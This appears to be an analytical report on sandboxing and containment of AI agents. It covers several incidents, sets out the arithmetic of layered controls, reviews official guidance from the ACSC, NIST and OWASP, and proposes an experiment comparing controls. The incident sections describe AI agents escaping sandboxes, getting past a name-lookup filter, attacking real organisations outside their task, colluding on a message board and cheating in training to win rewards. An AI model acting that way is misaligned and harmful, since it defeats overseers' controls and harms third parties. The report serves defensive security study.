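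The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach by then had not noticed the incidents.

The overall rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, depends on how many runs had an open connection and how many had a target that the model could not reach. It therefore does not measure how likely a model is to attack real systems when it finds an open connection. If only a few hundred runs had an open connection, the rate among them would be a few percent or less, still far higher than the overall rate.

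A simple check would have caught the error. Before the test began, each test machine would have tried to reach an outside address, and the test would not have started if any attempt succeeded. Anthropic lists validation of internet paths, live monitoring and closer reading of transcripts among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

### Cases after the summer

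Green also mentions that Google's Gemini model attacked some websites, and notes that outside investigators keep finding more traces of agent activity on public sites. OpenAI had another escape on 20 September. Press Trust of India reported that month that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on name lookups and used the lookups to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and, by 25 September, had announced a wider pause for its most capable models.

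A microVM does not filter name lookups by itself. The virtual-machine escapes that OpenAI confirmed in October are another reason not to rely on microVMs alone.

| Case | Boundary | First control to fail | Time to detection | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service, May to July | Broken | Separation between agents, through shared storage | 55 days from the first forbidden internet access through the service to recognition on 20 July | Removal of the service, microVMs, two layers of network rules |
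| Hugging Face's production systems, July | Broken | Dataset processing, which ran an outsider's code | Within days | Closed code paths, rebuilt machines, new credentials |
| Anthropic's tests at Irregular, from April | Missing | Network configuration | About three months for the earliest | Stopped cyber evaluations, more monitoring, closer checks on suppliers |
| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | Broken | Filter on name lookups | Five days at most | Stopped the run and paused work with the most capable models |

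### The arithmetic of layers

OpenAI's report concludes that each security goal needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls. Most of the benefit comes from independence. Suppose an agent has to get past a sandbox, a network filter and an alarm, and each is out of action 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are down at a given moment is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

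or one in a million.

Now suppose all three depend on one service, and a fault in that service disables them together 0.1% of the time. Each control still fails 1% of the time in total, so it fails about 0.9% of the time for reasons of its own. The chance that all three are down becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. The shared fault makes the joint failure a thousand times more likely and accounts for nearly all of it.

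An operator who tests the controls one at a time will measure a 1% failure rate for each, whether they fail independently or share a fault. But when one control is already down, the chance that the other two are also down is one in 10,000 if failures are independent and about one in ten with the shared fault. Adding a fourth control that depends on the same service barely lowers the risk. Moving one of the original three off that service lowers the risk of all three failing together to roughly one in 100,000.

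At OpenAI, several containment failures had a common cause, the package service. Agents used it to reach the internet, communicate across their separate containers and obtain stronger credentials. At Anthropic, the common cause was the staff's belief that the environment was offline. Because of this, they told the models it was offline, set no limits on targets and had less reason to watch for outside traffic.

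OpenAI also argues that agents facing several independent controls would have to defeat all of them simultaneously. That holds only if someone repairs each control soon after it fails. Suppose agents have a 1% chance each week of breaching each of three independent controls. If staff restore everything weekly, the chance that all three are breached in the same week at some point in 50 weeks is about one in 20,000. If nobody notices the breaches, each control has a 39% chance of having fallen by the end, and the chance that all three have is

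(1 − 0.99⁵⁰)³ ≈ 0.06

or 6%. The signing key that agents stole on 13 July and others reused on 19 July is an example of a breach that persisted. Rebuilding environments from clean copies on a schedule, with new keys, would limit this build-up even when no alarm has gone off.

### Infrastructure or models?

Security engineers outside the laboratories tend to blame the infrastructure. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident an operational security failure. OpenAI isolated the agents from each other but let them all reach a shared component with network access, which he considers plain bad design. He points out that browser makers assume their sandbox will eventually fail and prepare for it. The security company Akamai makes a similar case in *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner*, noting that every technique in the attack could have appeared in a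 2015 security test.

The techniques were old, so defenders had the means to stop them. Their age doesn't explain why hundreds of agents used them against a company unrelated to their task.

Anthropic also mainly blames infrastructure for its own incidents, describing them as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its models believed they were in a simulation because Anthropic had told them so. This explains the start of each run well, but the models' later behaviour less well. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never made it stop. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have.

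The internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. This was the best behaviour in the three incidents, but it did not protect the company, because the model had already broken into its application. Anthropic treats the model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign, while warning that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend.

OpenAI draws separate lessons for security and alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. The alignment lessons begin with training. The research model had learned to be persistent, and training sometimes rewarded it for cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. This kind of probing became more common over the training run that OpenAI examined.

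The test itself added to the pressure on agents to cheat. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of its 898 tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work for longer. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting that a task can't be done, would have taken away much of that pressure without any change to the network.

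Wijk and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the models' behaviour was itself a cause. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was out of scope, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. Hugging Face and OpenAI both say the agents were seeking the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents had worked out how to generate correct answers within hours of founding the board. They held back because they thought the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. As far as the investigators know, it did not. The attack was probably unnecessary even for cheating, so an operator could hardly have predicted it from what the agents stood to gain.

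The investigation had limits. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI, read about 1,300 very long transcripts largely with the help of AI agents, which they say were often unreliable, and let OpenAI redact non-public information. They say that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of them calls the incident "a major warning shot".

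In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt can reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. If a hundredfold reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, seven would still have taken part. The number might have been lower because agents recruited each other, but one agent was enough to start the main message board.

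Green sets out to judge other people's arguments about sandboxing, and the facts he collects support more than one side. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May and did not act, which was an operational failure. But agents were still finding ways out in September, after the company had spent two months strengthening its defences, so their persistence keeps exposing whatever weaknesses remain.

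Both explanations can be true of the break-in at Hugging Face. The models would probably have stayed contained if there had been no route through the package service, and they wouldn't have used the flaws if they had kept to their task. The laboratories can work on both the models and the containment, but a company that runs an incident agent on someone else's model can't retrain it, so it can work only on the containment.

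## Official guidance and comparative tests of the controls

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the fullest official advice for companies choosing controls for an agent that runs on someone else's model. ASD's ACSC published it in May 2026 with CISA and the NSA in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The agencies sort the risks into five groups. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its work needs. Design and configuration risks come from mistakes such as connecting a component that nobody has vetted. Behaviour risks include unintended shortcuts, as when an agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts. Structural risks arise when a fault spreads between connected agents and tools. Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent or tool caused an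 action.

In one of the agencies' hypothetical examples, an agent that installs patches can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider from outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The recommended controls would block this by limiting the agent's permissions to patching, checking who is making the request, and requiring a person to approve any deletion of logs.

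The guidance contains more than 100 recommendations. The most useful for the incident agent are to give each copy its own cryptographic identity, check its permissions at every request, and prevent it from writing to its logs. The company, not the agent, decides which actions need approval.

The agencies don't rank their recommendations, and some are weak. They suggest deny lists as a hard constraint, although Chen and Lin found gaps in most of the denylists they tested. They also suggest having several agents jointly approve actions of moderate risk, which adds little if the agents share a model and make the same mistakes. They mention network egress only as an example of something a person should approve. That isn't practical when a script opens hundreds of connections, so a deployer has to look elsewhere for advice on allowlists and name lookups.

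The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this advice rules out the incident agent, because cutting a server off from the network is not low-risk. A company that still wants one could follow the agencies' advice on phased deployment and begin with an agent that can only read logs and open tickets.

### NIST's unfinished work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has several projects on agents, most of them still in progress. Its recent documents use the term "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to do so. The new term doesn't mean that the documents concern more capable systems.

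NIST's control overlays project probably has the most detail to offer deployers. An overlay is a selection from NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, adapted to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists proposed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. When NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, it had released an outline only for predictive AI, so deployers of agents had nothing to apply yet.

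Work on identity is further along. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards apply to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 responses, and on 27 October NIST published ten design principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The principles call for temporary, revocable access and a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, so a misled model can't enlarge its own permissions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

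On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA also published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The NSA and CISA had already co-signed the May guidance, although National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the October publication the first government effort to help designers and deployers with the risks of agents. The October practices are more specific about containment and include single-use infrastructure, strict network allowlists routed through a monitored gateway, and decoys that reveal when an agent has left its intended area. Before restarting after an incident, the operator should confirm that its controls work, for example by replaying the agent's actions to see whether the strengthened controls would have stopped them.

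The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. Actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, so they fall outside the definition. This makes the definition hard for deployers to apply, because they often can't tell at first whether an injected instruction caused an action.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices address laboratories and neglect the outside companies that the laboratories' agents break into. It also objects that the list of things to monitor omits identity records, such as token use. The practices do address identity in part, by covering least privilege and revoking credentials. The piece is more persuasive on how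 long to keep logs. OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days after it happened, and by then a company that deletes its logs after 30 days could not have investigated it.

NIST also plans to revise its general guides to incident response and log management. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that isolating one machine may not stop a compromised agent, because it can keep acting through other tools and services.

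### What is binding, and on whom

None of this guidance binds private companies. US federal agencies already have to apply SP 800-53 controls, so the agent overlays could affect what they must do once NIST finishes them. OWASP (2025), a non-profit security organisation, released a list of ten risks for agentic applications, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, which also has no legal force. The list introduces a principle of "least agency", which Aikido, a security company, explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. This goes a little further than least privilege, because an incident agent might have permission to isolate hosts and still have to stop after each one.

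Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to track, document and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

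Article 55 applies to the company that provides the model. A business that buys access to the model and builds an incident agent with it normally has no duty under this article, though other laws, such as data protection laws, still require the business to secure personal data. The article doesn't define "adequate" or name any of the controls in the table below.

| Control | May guidance, six agencies | October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA | OWASP's heading |
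|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Separate domains for high-risk agents, sandboxes | Single-use infrastructure, ways to contain agents quickly | ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution |
| Egress | Human approval, as an example | Strict allowlist through a monitored gateway | None |
| Credentials | An identity for each agent, permissions checked at each request | Least privilege, revocation after an incident | ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse |
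| Supply chain | Approved tools and versions, list of components | Rebuilding from verified code, images and settings | ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| Data integrity | Input filters, trust levels for sources | Treating agents' output as a possible attack on monitors | ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning |
| Logging | Logs that agents can't write to | Tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs | None |
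| Recovery | Versioning and rollback | Checking containment before a restart | None |

OWASP's list is the weakest on what to do after an attack, because it is organised by risk. The October practices say little about poisoned memory, and the May guidance says little about networks. Neither government document sets a minimum strength for a sandbox, although the NCSC, which co-signed the May guidance, has elsewhere recommended a hypervisor. A company that combined all three would have a long list of controls but no indication of which ones prevent the most harm. The May guidance acknowledges that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

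### Five gaps in the research

Rashidi's survey of July 2026 gives a fuller account of how little researchers have compared these controls. He searched for papers from 2023 onwards on the boundary between an agent and the machine it runs on, and included 39. He checked each paper's title, authors and main claim against its abstract page, sorted the papers into 17 categories and released the classification as a data file. Of the 39, 31 appeared in 2025 or 2026. Reading across the categories, he identified five gaps:

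1. None of the five papers on isolation and six on access control tests its design against one from the other group on a shared benchmark.
2. Developers of these controls don't retest them with the tricks known to defeat real policies, such as the commands that Chen and Lin found.
3. Researchers study files that change after a check separately from tools whose descriptions change after approval, although rechecking just before use might help with both.
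4. Designs for enforcing policies assume that somebody wrote the policy correctly.
5. Researchers have measured how often agents overstep harmless tasks, but nobody has tested whether access controls would stop them.

The survey has one author, so no second person checked how he classified the papers, and he acknowledges that some fit several categories. Eight categories contain a single paper, which may mean that the subject is new or that his search missed other papers. He didn't repeat any experiments. The text is also careless in places, giving the number of broader surveys he excluded as two in one place, three in another and four in a third.

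The isolation category is a more serious problem for his comparison. One of its five papers concerns letting a person take over from an agent, and two mainly concern saving and undoing changes. The other two are IsolateGPT, which separates an agent's components, and ceLLMate, which filters a browser's requests. The designs don't include ordinary containers, gVisor or microVMs, the options most deployers choose between. So the gap he describes is real but probably wider than his count suggests.

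No later study appears to have closed any of the five gaps. Some work compares similar designs. For example, *Language-Based Agent Control* tested ELBA and CaMeL on the same messaging tasks. But both designs track where data came from, so the result can't help a company choose between a stronger sandbox and narrower credentials.

### A comparison that would help a deployer

A useful experiment could test those two options on the incident agent, separately and together. Engineers would build a copy of the company's network with fake data and replay past alerts in four set-ups:

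- a plain container with one long-lived key
- a microVM with the same key
- a plain container with a narrow token for each task
- a microVM with narrow tokens

The model, harness, network rules and spending limit would stay the same. Several administrators would each have a day to write the token policies from the same description, so that the results would include the effects of ordinary mistakes.

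Each set-up would face the same kinds of attack: a request to isolate payroll planted in a log, a malicious package, a container with a known flaw, commands that get past denylists, and a file or tool description that changes after approval. Some harmless tasks would include bait, such as a colleague's password left within reach. The attackers would get equal time to adapt to each set-up, since an attack designed for a container is a poor test of a microVM. In some runs, the engineers would instruct the agent to cause the harm. Otherwise, a set-up might look secure only because the model refused to attack it.

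The engineers would judge harm by the state of the machines, such as whether payroll was offline or a fake password had reached an outside server. They should report results for each kind of attack, because an average depends on the mix of attacks tested. Neither a microVM nor a narrow token handles every attack, since the first can't stop a valid request to isolate payroll and the second can't repair a flaw in the kernel.

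They would also record how many harmless tasks the agent completed and how much each set-up cost in computing and staff time. A company could then estimate its expected cost per task:

expected cost = c + (1 − w) × v + a × s × L

Here c is the cost of running the set-up, w the share of tasks completed, and v the cost of having a person do a task that the agent fails. The share of tasks that attackers target is a, the share of attacks that cause harm is s, and L is the average loss when one does. With invented results, a v of $50 and an L of $1 million, the comparison might look like this:

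| Set-up | c | w | s | Cost if 1 task in 10,000 is attacked | Cost if 1 in 1,000,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container, one key | $0.10 | 95% | 60% | $62.60 | $3.20 |
| MicroVM, one key | $0.15 | 95% | 45% | $47.65 | $3.10 |
| Container, narrow tokens | $0.60 | 90% | 15% | $20.60 | $5.75 |
| MicroVM, narrow tokens | $0.65 | 90% | 5% | $10.65 | $5.70 |

Testing the controls together matters because their combined effect can't be worked out from the separate results. In this example, the microVM alone cuts harmful attacks to three quarters of the original rate, and the tokens alone cut them to one quarter. If the two effects simply multiplied, about 11% of attacks would still cause harm. A measured rate of 5% would mean the controls reinforce each other, while a rate near 15% would mean the microVM adds almost nothing once the tokens are in place.

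The engineers would need about 140 attacked runs for each set-up to distinguish reliably between harm rates of 5% and 15%. Even a set-up with no harm in 140 runs could have a true harm rate of about 2%. The engineers would also have to repeat the test after changing the model, since a more capable model might find new routes.

With these invented figures, narrow tokens are worth adding to the microVM if attackers target more than about one task in 133,000. A company that handles 40 alerts a day would take about nine years to handle 133,000, so the tokens are worth adding if it expects more than one attack in that time.
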